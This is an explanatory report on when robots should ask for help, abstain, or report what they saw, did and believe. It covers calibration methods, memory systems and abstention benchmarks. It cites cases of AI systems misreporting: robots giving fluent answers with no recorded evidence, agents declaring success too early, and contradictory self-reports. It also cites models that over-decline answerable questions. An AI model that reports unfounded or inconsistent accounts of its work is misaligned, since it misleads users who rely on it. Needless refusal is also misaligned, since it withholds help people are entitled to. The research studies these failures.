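The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a robot's owner has only one. With only 19 cases, about one set in 100 would produce a threshold that keeps the right option less than roughly 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by using 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, which gave them a 99% chance of drawing a set that met their target. Labelling 400 cases took about 1.5 hours for single decisions and 4 hours for tasks with several steps.

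A robot that makes ten independent decisions in a task, each with a 90% chance of being right, gets all ten right only 35% of the time. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo therefore treats each calibration task as one case and uses the lowest score the model gave to a right option at any step. The resulting threshold applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

### How often KnowNo asked

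Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls. The instructions were unclear about which object the person meant, how many to move, or where to put them. KnowNo's success rate was closer overall to the 85% target than those of five alternatives, including one that asked the language model whether it was certain.

They then used real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the language model was given. A mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put them in a drawer or the right waste bin, among other tasks. The researchers mainly compared their method with a simpler one that starts with the highest-scoring option and adds others until their total score passes a set level. They tuned that level so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often, which let them compare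 how much help each method needed.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
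| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The questions clearly helped, and KnowNo needed fewer of them than the simpler method. But in the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks despite a target of 85%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the arm can carry out the plan, that the text description of the scene is correct, and that people answer accurately.

Poor confidence estimates make a robot ask more questions. When GPT-3.5 replaced the original language model in a test without the physical robot, KnowNo still met the 85% target for plan success, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. GPT-3.5's bias toward certain answer letters had made its scores less informative.

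### Acting, asking or learning

A robot using KnowNo asks what the person wants, which doesn't help much when the instruction is clear but the robot lacks the skill. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the method to cover missing skills as well as unclear instructions.

Their robot starts with movements instead of written plans. A learned controller proposes ten ways to move, and a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show next, imagines the result of each. A vision-language model describes the imagined results in words, for example "the robot places the cup in the left bin". The program merges descriptions that mean the same thing, adds "none of the above", and uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. What happens next depends on those options:

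- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person what they want, then checks the options again.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control and correct the movement.

The third response takes more effort from the person, but the robot can learn from it. A small additional network learns the difference between what the controller would have done and what the person did. The robot can then apply that correction to half of the proposed movements and leave the other half unchanged, so that it keeps its old skills. This changes how the controller behaves, so the engineers have to recalibrate the threshold.

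The vision-language model tends to be overconfident when all the proposed movements look alike. In one example, the user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and every proposed movement uses the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favours that hole. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and judge the movements under each meaning. Because the user might be left-handed, "none of the above" then gets some probability.

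They calibrated the system on 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction, with a target of 85%. The table shows the results of 20 trials in which a real robot arm received an ambiguous instruction to put a cup in one of two bins. The uncalibrated method also used a vision-language model to choose a movement, but had no calibrated threshold.

| Method | Succeeded | Acted wrongly | Rightly asked for help | Asked for help needlessly |
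|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated choice | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Calibrated, after learning from people | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Calibration reduced wrong actions from eight trials to two. After learning, the robot succeeded more often and no longer needed anyone to take over, but it acted wrongly in four trials, an increase too small to establish a trend. Still, a robot that learns a skill stops asking for help with it, even when it should ask.

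On the cup task, people had to intervene during an average of 6% of the robot's steps with the new method, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot requested help because several copies of its controller disagreed. Copies may disagree about how to grasp a cup even if every grasp would work, so disagreement can trigger unnecessary requests. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers counted each clarifying question as a single step of intervention, although a person who has to stop what they are doing to answer may find it more disruptive than that.

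The coverage guarantee again holds only if the imagined results match what would really happen and the descriptions are accurate. Inserting a block into a hole requires precise contact, which the world model predicts less well, and success on that task after learning fell slightly short of the target.

### Noticing and reporting a failure

A robot may also discover that it needs help only after something has gone wrong, and it has to notice the failure before it can report it. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024) built a system for this on Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot that collects parts for an assembly task and puts them in a caddy.

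The system stores explicit conditions and effects for each action. Picking up the caddy should remove it from the table, so if the camera still detects the caddy there, the action has failed. The system also records how often each action succeeds. It estimates a plan's chance of success by multiplying the success rates of the steps, which treats them as independent even though they sometimes aren't.

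The robot keeps separate records of its results under different conditions, such as normal operation, a power failure and a jammed gripper. It compares its most recent results with each set of records and switches to the set that fits best. If driving and moving the arm still work but closing the gripper fails, a jam is the most likely explanation. The robot can then predict, without trying them, that other grasps will fail.

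In one demonstration, a Fetch robot estimated its chance of retrieving a gearbox part at 0.96. The researchers then cut power to its motors without informing the system. The robot still estimated its chance of approaching a screw at 1.0, because it had no evidence of a problem. After two commands produced no movement, it lowered its estimate for retrieving the gearbox part to 0.

These records can also make a question unnecessary. When someone told Fetch to pick up "a gear", either of two gears would do, and it chose the small one, which it had grasped more reliably in the past (83% compared with 77%). When a partial jam stopped the gripper from closing fully, Fetch chose the large gear instead.

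Thierauf and colleagues then showed 20 people videos of Fetch, with its gripper jammed, responding in five ways to an instruction to pick up the caddy. Participants rated their trust in each robot from 1 to 7.

| What the robot did | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Failed without comment | 2.33 |
| Failed, then said that it couldn't pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
| Failed, then said that its gripper was jammed | 3.82 |
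| Warned that it couldn't pick up the caddy, then scooped it up when told to | 4.01 |
| Warned that it couldn't pick up the caddy, and scooped it up unprompted | 4.53 |

People trusted each of the last three robots significantly more than either of the first two. The differences among those three were not statistically significant, nor was the difference between failing silently and admitting the failure. The last two robots also completed the task, so their higher ratings may have little to do with what they said. The fairest test of explanations compares the second and third robots, which failed in the same way but gave different amounts of information. One participant commented that knowing about the jam might make the problem easier to fix.

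The robot could name the jam only because the researchers had already recorded and labelled that condition. In another demonstration, it said it couldn't fetch a screw "because grasping does not grasp", which identifies the failed action but not the cause. Robots built on newer models may not notice that they have failed, in which case they won't ask for help. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview by Grid Robotics, reports that agents often declare success too early and that vision-language models used as judges share this bias.

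### Wording a request that a person can act on

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes robots that assembled flat-pack furniture. When a step failed, the robots asked a person for a specific action, because a statement like "I can't pick up the caddy" describes a problem without telling the listener what to do about it. The robots then carried on by themselves.

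Robots normally use a model of language to work out which action a person's words refer to. Inverse semantics runs that process backwards. The robot starts with the action it needs, considers different wordings, and uses the model to predict how a listener would interpret each one. If a* is the action it needs, it chooses the words w that make the following probability as high as possible:

P(listener does a* | w, scene)

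Suppose the robot needs a white table leg that is out of reach on a black table, and two other white legs are on the floor. If a listener picks at random among the legs that fit the description, "Hand me the white leg" has a one-in-three chance of getting the right one. "Hand me the white leg on the black table" should get it almost every time. "Help me" would leave the listener to guess both the action and the object.

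The researchers tested the requests online and in a study where people helped real robots. Specific requests led to more effective help than a fixed one such as "help me". The method depends on how well the robot's model predicts how a listener will interpret a request, and on whether the robot has identified the right remedy. A precise request for a table leg doesn't help if the problem is a jammed gripper.

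### ASIMOV-Agentic

When one model talks and another, a vision-language-action model (VLA), moves the robot, the talking model has to judge whether the VLA can do the job. According to Parada, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests whether the talking model can predict if a task is possible, ask for help, and refuse unsafe calls involving the VLA. Hansen and Xu add that the model has to monitor the surroundings and enforce safety constraints.

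*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists payload limits, reach limits and decisions about whether to stop or continue among the conditions that the benchmark covers. For example, someone might ask a robot whose arm can lift 3 kilograms to move a pot of soup that weighs 5. The reasoning model should detect that the pot is too heavy before it calls the VLA, even though the instruction is clear and the pot is in plain view. If the robot can't tell how full the pot is, it should find out or ask.

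Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 refers readers to a separate safety report for results on resolving uncertainty. The card also tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport.

Such a benchmark would also need to score whether a model avoids unnecessary requests for help, since a model that asked every time would never miss a case where it should have asked. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends that evaluators report the number of clarifying questions and human interventions alongside success.

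Test results can also depend on whether the model is controlling a robot. In an experiment that the overview cites, six leading models refused 72% of hazardous requests presented as text but only 18% when they controlled a real robot. The experiment was about refusals, but its results suggest that a model might also recognise the need for help in a written test and then fail to ask when controlling a robot.

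### When asking defeats the purpose

People use robots to save themselves work, and a robot that keeps asking for help may not save much. KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of its food-sorting runs with a target success rate of only 75%, and a higher target would normally mean more questions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that completing a long series of steps doesn't show that a robot can take over a job if a person has to keep repairing its plan.

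The response time and the burden on the person also vary from question to question. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighing both against the value of help. An owner in the next room can answer in seconds, but one at work may not see the question until the evening. Someone who has answered ten questions that morning may be more annoyed by the eleventh and pay less attention to it, making the answer less reliable.

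The best reply to this objection is that the cost rule already limits most questions to cases where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. The table applies the rule to three mistakes, using invented costs. A question has a cost of 1 when the owner is at home and 5 when the robot would have to wait for an answer.

| Possible mistake | Cost of the mistake | Owner at home: ask below | Owner out: ask below |
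|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a mug on the wrong shelf | 2 | 50% confidence | Never ask |
| Pouring away someone's coffee | 10 | 90% confidence | 50% confidence |
| Putting a metal bowl in the microwave | 200 | 99.5% confidence | 97.5% confidence |

On these figures, the robot can put most things away without asking, but still ask about the microwave even when it is almost sure. Besides acting or asking, it could leave the coffee where it is and do another job first, or lift the mug slightly to feel whether it is full. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* points out that such checks have their own drawbacks and risks.

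*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a similar approach for software agents, in which a small model checks an agent's proposed actions and decides whether to execute them, ask the user or refuse. Adjusting a single threshold adapts the model to users with different tolerance for risk, without retraining. A household robot could use the same idea, although its actions are often harder to reverse than a change to a file.

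KnowNo's basic guarantee limits how often the robot chooses wrongly, but a mug on the wrong shelf counts as much as a metal bowl in the microwave. Engineers could calibrate a separate, stricter threshold for dangerous actions, but they would need at least 199 labelled cases to limit the error rate to 0.5%. With fewer, the robot would have to ask every time.

Someone also has to estimate how bad each mistake would be. An engineer can program the robot in advance to treat fires and broken glass as serious, but the value of a particular mug depends on its owner. A robot that treats a keepsake as an ordinary mug may pick it up without asking, even if its confidence in its grip is perfectly calibrated.

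## Reports of what the robot has seen and done

A robot can answer the question "Is the bathroom floor wet?" in at least three ways, and each answer is true under different conditions.

| Answer | What it is | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "The floor is dry." | A claim about the world | The floor is dry now |
| "It was dry when I was in there at nine." | A report of an observation | The robot was in the bathroom at nine and its camera picked up a dry floor |
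| "I haven't been in the bathroom today." | A report that it observed nothing | The robot has stayed out of the bathroom all day |

If a robot saw at nine that the bathroom floor was dry, its report of what it saw is still true even if someone has showered since and the floor may now be wet. A robot that has never been in the bathroom could say that the floor is dry and be right by chance. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the question of whether the bathroom floor is dry to show why such guesses are dangerous, since an elderly user who believes the robot may walk in and slip.

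A robot can be right that a bathroom floor is dry without having any record of it. To report what it saw, or that it saw nothing, the robot needs a record of where it has been and when. A photo of dry tiles doesn't help much unless the robot stored the time and place with it. If there are no photos of the bathroom, the robot may have stayed out, gone in without saving any, or deleted them later. *Learning to Live* (2026), by a research team at the robot maker AgiBot, describes a memory system that logs the robot's positions for such cases. If the system has no stored image from around the requested time, it can check whether the robot was in the right place, then look for a frame in the raw video.

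### Answering from memory or going to look

In embodied question answering, a robot answers questions about a place by observing it. The robot either answers from stored video of an earlier trip (the episodic-memory form) or explores until it has seen enough to answer (the active form). OpenEQA, a benchmark from 2024, includes both forms. A language model compares each answer with a person's and scores it from 1 to 5, and the benchmark converts the score to a scale from 0% to 100%.

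Recent models do well on the active form. In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.5% on 184 OpenEQA questions when it could take up to 40 actions in a scanned building. Answering from the wording of the question alone, without looking at the building, scored 38.9%.

Some household questions require both memory and exploration. To answer "Are we missing anything we usually have for breakfast?", a robot has to recall several mornings and then check the kitchen. *Enter the Mind Palace* (Ginting, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, at each step, can recall a stored image, move to a new viewpoint or answer. It sorts its images by trip and by area, so it can look up the kitchen on a particular day. It can also stop searching its memory when only one area is likely to contain the object, or when more images wouldn't change where it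 goes next.

The researchers tested the system on 150 questions about simulated and real sites, using GPT-4o throughout. It scored 65.0% while recalling about 23 images per question. A model that received 100 stored images but couldn't explore scored 52.9%, and one that received 100 images and could explore scored 43.7%. Extra images and freedom to move were therefore not enough without a good way to choose among them. With the rule for stopping early, the system recalled about 16 images per question and scored 61.8%.

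### Questions a robot should decline

These tests assume that every question has an answer the robot can find. To see how often that is true, Wu and colleagues showed 50 people videos of indoor spaces filmed from a moving viewpoint. Each person wrote two questions about each of five videos, which gave 500 questions. Two annotators then tried to answer them from the videos, and a third person settled conflicts. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked the context needed for an answer. People asking about their own homes might ask fewer or more such questions, since they know the rooms but may word their questions less carefully.

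A robot should abstain from such a question, which means declining to answer and giving a reason. Wu and colleagues identified five types of question that a robot should decline and used them to build a benchmark, AbstainEQA. It pairs 1,636 of these questions with 1,636 answerable ones from OpenEQA. The main measure is recall, the percentage of unanswerable questions that a model declines. The table shows the recall of people and two of the models for each type.

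| Type | Example | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailability: the video doesn't show the answer | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 99.1% | 86.3% | 51.9% |
| Actionability limitation: someone would have to touch something | "What is inside the box in the center of the living room?" | 98.7% | 60.9% | 25.1% |
| False presupposition: the question assumes something untrue | "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?", when there is no teddy bear | 94.2% | 39.7% | 13.2% |
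| Referential underspecification: several things fit the description | "What is on the white cabinet?", when there are several | 88.6% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Preference dependence: the answer is a matter of taste | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 75.2% | 15.1% | 13.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall recall of the six models, at 42.79%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.04%. People scored 91.17%. A robot should ask for clarification when several things fit the description in a question, but no model declined to answer more than 11% of such questions.

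The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Any response that offers a possible answer counts as a failure to abstain, even if it offers several. A robot that described what was on each white cabinet would fail, although its owner might be satisfied. In a check, GPT-4o, which did the scoring, also recognised only 85% of the abstentions that people had labelled. Neither problem is large enough to explain a gap of 48 percentage points. The types also depend on the robot, since a robot with an arm could open the box in the living room.

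Unanswerable questions also wasted the robot's time. In the active form, an agent reached its target in 77% of cases with clear questions but 61% with faulty ones. Faulty questions also raised the average number of images it processed from 36 to 51.

Larger models weren't reliably better at abstaining. In the Qwen3-VL family, recall rose from 23.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 33.9% for the 8-billion model, but fell to 31.3% for the 32-billion model. Recall was lower still, at 21.7%, for the version of the 32-billion model that reasons before it answers.

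Telling a model that it might need to abstain made it decline more questions, whether or not they were answerable. The prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recall on unanswerable questions from 28.6% to 75.9%, but the model also declined so many answerable ones that its accuracy in telling the two kinds apart stayed at about 60%. An exploring agent with a more detailed prompt declined almost every question.

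Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, raised both recall and accuracy to more than 80%. However, a model fine-tuned without any images was just as accurate, and a simple classifier based on the words in the question came within a percentage point. The models had learned that questions with words like "who" should usually be declined, so they would refuse to say who put the vase on the table even if the images showed the person doing it.

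### Results from newer models

AbstainEQA's published scores are from December 2025, and companies have since replaced all the leading models in it. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,721 questions about 598 videos, mostly of household activities. They asked each question both with an ordinary prompt and with one that allowed the model to answer, guess or decline.

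| Questions the model declined | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, ordinary prompt | 47.9% | 39.4% |
| Unanswerable, prompt that allows declining | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Answerable, prompt that allows declining | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Unanswerable, ordinary prompt and no video at all | 5.2% | 15.8% |

Unlike Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the earlier study, these models could follow the second prompt without refusing answerable questions. But all the unanswerable questions in this test are about something the video doesn't show, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already declined questions of that type 86.3% of the time on AbstainEQA. So the results don't show whether newer models have improved at spotting false assumptions or ambiguous descriptions. The last row also raises a concern about using these models in robots, because a model may still answer when a broken camera gives it no images.

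When evidence is incomplete, a hedged guess is sometimes more useful than declining to answer. If the robot hasn't been in the bathroom but has seen wet footprints leading out of it, the most useful answer is that it hasn't looked but the floor is probably wet. Zhang, Liu and colleagues included 429 questions of this kind, in which the robot can't see the answer but visible clues narrow it down. With the ordinary prompt, the two models in the table nearly always stated their guess as a fact or declined to give one. Even with the second prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra gave a suitably hedged guess only 49.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 24.3%.

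Training can teach this third response. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B in the conventional way, to refuse whenever the answer wasn't visible, it declined 91.6% of the questions that called for a guess and 15.7% of the answerable ones. When they trained it to guess from clues instead, its rate of suitable guesses rose from 1.6% to 40.4%, and it declined only 2.1% of the answerable questions.

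Other recent tests also found that models usually answer even when the evidence is missing. *EgoPass-Bench* (2026) uses video from a camera worn by a person, and 72 of its questions have "insufficient evidence" as the right answer. Nine of the 14 model configurations got none of these right, and the best got eight. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three of four models never declined a question about images they hadn't received. The fourth, Gemma-4, declined all 300 questions about whether views were consistent but only 21 of 700 about counting. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) attributes such failures to models' strong expectations from language and to training that rewards an answer whether or not the image supports it.

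### "What did you do this morning?"

A robot needs an execution log to answer this question. For the kitchen robot, part of the log might look like this:

| Time | Action | Object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Open | Cupboard | Succeeded |
| 09:03 | Grasp | Blue mug | Failed |
| 09:04 | Grasp | Blue mug | Succeeded |

In 2016, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso proposed the task of putting such records into words and named it verbalization. According to *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026), early systems combined logs with grammar rules. A template such as "At [time] I picked up the [object]" turns the last entry into "At 9:04 I picked up the blue mug". The sentence is as accurate as the log, but engineers have to prepare a template for every kind of question.

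Researchers later trained neural networks to answer questions directly from a robot's recordings. These networks did poorly on unfamiliar experiences and on questions worded differently from those in training. Many recent systems instead describe the recordings in text and have a language model search the descriptions. If someone asks whether anything went wrong, the model can find a failed grasp even if nobody wrote a template for that question.

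After a few weeks, the log is too long for a language model to read every time someone asks a question. Bärmann and colleagues therefore arrange it as a tree. The lowest level holds individual observations. Higher levels hold short summaries, first of events, then of the goals those events served, and then of longer periods such as a day. To answer a question, a language model starts with the summaries at the top and opens the branches that look relevant.

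Their system also forgets. By default, a raw observation lasts 15 minutes and the record of a goal lasts a day. When an entry expires, a language model rates its relevance, α, and the system calculates

new expiry time = old expiry time + α × default lifetime

For example, an observation of the blue mug might expire at 9:15. The system then deletes it if α is 0 or keeps it for another two hours if α is 8. The owner can influence the ratings. In one conversation, the robot could say only that it had met a human in the kitchen, and the user replied that the person's identity would have been important. Later, the robot gave the date and the name of the person it had met.

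A deleted entry leaves a placeholder that covers the same period, so the robot can say that it has forgotten what happened rather than that nothing happened.

### What a compressed memory loses

Bärmann and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on simulated household recordings. The table shows the results for their longest histories, each made from 25 episodes.

| Memory | Fully correct answers | Text read per question |
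|---|---|---|
| A list of goals with their details, nothing deleted | 71% | 37,000 tokens |
| A tree of summaries, nothing deleted | 24% | 11,100 tokens |
| A tree of summaries, with forgetting | 17% | 10,200 tokens |

Most of the loss came from the tree, before the system had deleted anything. The language model often failed to reach the details through the summaries. A summary such as "I tidied the kitchen" gives little indication that the details beneath it mention a blue mug. The list worked much better at this length, but the longer the robot works, the more text the model has to read.

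The researchers also used 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot. They asked 50 questions, each after the relevant details would normally have expired. They then told the robot what it should have remembered and asked 50 similar questions about later events.

| Memory of ARMAR-7's recordings | At least partly correct, first round | At least partly correct, after feedback |
|---|---|---|
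| Tree with forgetting | 24% | 48% |
| Tree without forgetting | 56% | 36% |

At first, forgetting made the robot lose more than half of its useful answers. After the feedback, the forgetting robot did better than the one that kept everything, with a memory about half the size. The difference in the second round was six questions, and real users would rarely give such well-aimed feedback, so this is only weak evidence that forgetting can help.

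The team then ran the system live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. New events took 47 seconds on average to enter the tree, and 7.2 minutes at worst, so the robot might be less able to report what it has just done than what it did an hour ago. The researchers published example conversations from this period but no success rate.

### A day in an office

AgiBot's test in *Learning to Live* has scores, but for only six questions. The company's A3 Ultra robot recorded video in an office building for 24 hours from 9 p.m. on 21 October 2026. A small model then searched the recording for new events and picked out 256 stretches of video. A larger model described them, and the finished memory contained 1,296 images with times and descriptions.

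When a user asked at 12:30 where his jacket was, the system replied that it had last seen the jacket on a chair in the pantry at about 12:18, and showed him the image. Another user asked who owned two cups in a meeting room. The system found that one attendee had brought the green cup. The black cup had been there before anyone arrived, so the system said it couldn't tell whose it was. A simpler method might have assigned the black cup to whoever was sitting nearest.

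The team compared the system with a general coding agent that had only the raw video and background materials, and with the same agent when it also had the finished memory. All three setups used the same language model and answered every question three times.

| System | Score out of 30 | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with the video | 24 | 16 minutes |
| Coding agent with the video and the memory | 28.5 | 9 minutes |
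| AgiBot's system | 29.5 | 81 seconds |

The memory clearly saved time, although these figures leave out the time spent building it. The difference in accuracy is less certain. The agent with only the video lost some points because it found the right person but didn't compare the face with the photos that would have supplied a name. AgiBot also graded the answers itself. Its system built the memory from the recording afterwards, so the test doesn't show how well the robot would have answered while working.

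### How false reports arise

A robot may have no record of an event because its camera was pointing the other way or its software classed the event as unimportant. People can tell the robot what happened, but it then has to remember who told it. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that does this. If the robot sees a laptop on the sofa, the memory stores an observation, but if Bob tells the robot that the laptop is there, the memory stores the fact that Bob said so. Without that distinction, the robot could report having seen something it had only been told.

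The robot may retrieve the wrong record even if the right one exists. In an example from the same paper, Bob's coffee timer is normally set to 8:30 at weekends. One night he sets it to 4:00 by mistake, and the robot corrects it to 7:00. When someone asks what the wrong setting was, a system that stores its memories as plain text answers 8:30, which is in its records but belongs to a different event.

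Separate searches can also lead the robot to contradict itself. During the weeks of live operation, a user asked ARMAR-7 whether it had reached the fridge, and it said no. When asked why not, it said it had never tried. The user then asked both questions at once, and the robot replied that it had stopped on the way and that its history didn't include the reason. Each question had started a new search of the memory, and nothing checked the answers against each other.

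The hardest error to notice is a fluent answer that isn't based on anything the robot recorded. In Garg, Pandey and colleagues' *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), a simulated robot had to travel to an object and then answer multiple-choice questions about things along the route. It failed to reach the object in all 200 trials, moving about a metre on average and usually getting stuck. It still answered 45.5% of the 800 questions correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. The robot's model scored 45.4% when given only the questions, the answer choices and the name of the target room, and 57.4% when given images from the correct route.

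The model was small, with 4 billion parameters, so a larger one would probably get more from the images. The result still shows that correct answers don't prove a robot has seen what it describes. Asking it to point to its evidence would help, but someone has to check that the evidence supports the answer. Garg and colleagues found that their own benchmark sometimes failed this check. For some questions about whether an object had disappeared from view, every image listed as evidence still showed the object.

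## Reports of belief

A robot puts a mug in the cupboard and leaves the kitchen, and its owner then moves the mug to the table. If the robot now says that the mug is in the cupboard, it is wrong, but it may be right if it says that it believes the mug is there, because a report of a false belief can be true. To check that report, someone needs to know what it is for a robot to believe something.

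### When a machine has beliefs

In his influential paper *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that it is legitimate to say a machine has a belief if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered the statement useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

If the robot believes that the mug is in the cupboard, people can predict that it will open the cupboard when someone asks for the mug. An engineer with the full program could in principle make the same prediction by simulating the robot and the kitchen, but McCarthy pointed out that the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and that people usually can't observe a program's exact state. Talking about beliefs also helps with repairs. The engineer can first identify the false belief, then look for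 where the program stores it and what caused it.

The machine doesn't have to store its beliefs as sentences. In a 1976 draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy proposed criteria for judging the whole set of beliefs that someone ascribes to a machine. A good set should:

- include the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it
- change gradually, as the machine makes observations, receives messages or draws conclusions
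- be as consistent as possible
- explain the machine's behaviour as doing what it believes will achieve its goals
- include whatever the machine asserts, unless it has a goal that involves lying
- contain no more beliefs than necessary

More than one set of beliefs might meet these criteria reasonably well, so McCarthy suggested that a machine believes something only if every reasonably good set includes it.

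The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea called the intentional stance. To predict a robot's behaviour this way, people assume it is rational. They work out what it should believe, given what it has been able to perceive, and what it should want, given its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way really has beliefs.

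McCarthy put more weight on what happens inside the machine. He noted that a belief may never show in behaviour, as when someone thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so.

### Is it only a way of talking?

McCarthy wrote that even a thermostat can have beliefs, which the philosopher John Searle found absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that it was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right.

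Searle argued that such descriptions are convenient for the people who use them, but that the thermostat itself believes nothing. He also argued that a program can't give meaning to its symbols, because it only follows rules about their form. In his Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese uses a rulebook to write fluent replies to Chinese messages without understanding any of the symbols. By the same argument, a robot could produce the sentence "the mug is in the cupboard" without meaning anything by it.

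The usual reply to the charge of convenience is that only some descriptions work. Anyone who assumed that the robot believed the mug was in the dishwasher would make wrong predictions. McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker can't prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never fit the same message unless it is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message because it does so little that many descriptions fit it. Far fewer descriptions fit a robot that fetches, searches and answers questions. McCarthy accepted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but he wanted a theory to cover the simplest cases, just as the number system includes zero and one.

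The problem of meaning is harder to dismiss. One reply is that a robot's symbol for the mug is connected to real mugs through its cameras and gripper, unlike the symbols in the Chinese room. Searle answered that cameras would only supply the person in the room with more symbols. Philosophers still disagree about this, and building better robots may not settle the question.

A robot's belief report can be useful whether or not the robot really has beliefs. Someone who agrees with Searle can take "the robot believes the mug is in the cupboard" to mean that the robot has an internal state that carries this information and guides what it does. Engineers can investigate whether the robot has such a state and whether its report matches that state.

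### Assertions and belief reports

When a robot says where a mug is, the truth of its statement depends on the mug's location, but when it says where it believes the mug is, the truth depends on the robot's internal state.

| Where the mug is | Where the robot's internal state places it | "The mug is in the cupboard" | "I believe the mug is in the cupboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | Cupboard | True | True |
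| Cupboard | Table | False to the robot's belief, but true | False |
| Table | Cupboard | False | True |
| Table | Table | False | False |

People also use "I think" or "I believe" to express doubt. A robot with calibrated confidence could reserve these phrases for when it is less sure.

Although the two statements have different truth conditions, people usually arrive at them in the same way. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone asked "Do you think there will be a third world war?" considers the state of the world rather than searching their mind for a belief, just as they would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency.

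Engineers can build this procedure into a robot. *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness* (Schubert, 2005) describes a mechanism called ASK that searches for an answer in what the robot knows and can draw simple conclusions from that knowledge. To find out whether it knows that the mug is in the cupboard, the robot runs ASK on the statement "the mug is in the cupboard". If the answer is yes, the robot concludes that it knows this, and if the answer is no, it concludes that it doesn't. To find out whether it believes the mug is somewhere else, the robot has to run ASK on the opposite statement too, because a "no" to the first could also mean that it doesn't know either way.

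ASK has to stop after a reasonable amount of work. A robot can count as knowing that cats have no wings even if it has never considered the question, because the answer is easy to derive. If asked whether 76,543 is prime, it should say that it doesn't immediately know, then work it out.

Transparency also helps explain a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, since people are often unaware of the weather, yet it is absurd to assert. By saying that it is raining, speakers present themselves as believing it, and then they deny that they do. Someone who follows Evans's procedure never asserts this, because the considerations that lead them to say "it is raining" also lead them to say "I believe it is raining".

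### When speech and movement use different information

Evans's procedure works for a robot if the part that answers questions and the part that controls the arm use the same information, but in many current robots they don't.

Suppose a language model answers the owner's questions from the execution log, while a VLA controls the arm using live camera images. The log still lists the mug as in the cupboard. The robot returns to the kitchen, and its owner asks where it thinks the mug is. The language model answers, "I believe it's in the cupboard." The owner then asks for the mug, the language model passes the request to the VLA, and the arm reaches for the table. There are at least three ways to describe what the robot believed.

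| Description | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The robot believes the mug is in the cupboard | The answer | The movement |
| The robot believes the mug is on the table | The movement | The answer, unless the robot was lying |
| The language model has the mug in the cupboard, and the VLA has it on the table | The answer and the movement | What the robot as a whole believes |

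McCarthy's criteria conflict here. The robot's assertions should be among its beliefs, which favours the cupboard, but its beliefs should also explain its behaviour, which favours the table. If both descriptions are reasonably good, his rule implies that the robot as a whole believes neither. The third description is the most useful because it predicts both what the robot will say and what it will do.

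The language model followed Evans's procedure correctly, using all the information it had to infer where the mug was and then reporting the result. Its answer accurately reflected the log but would mislead an owner who wanted to know where the arm was about to go.

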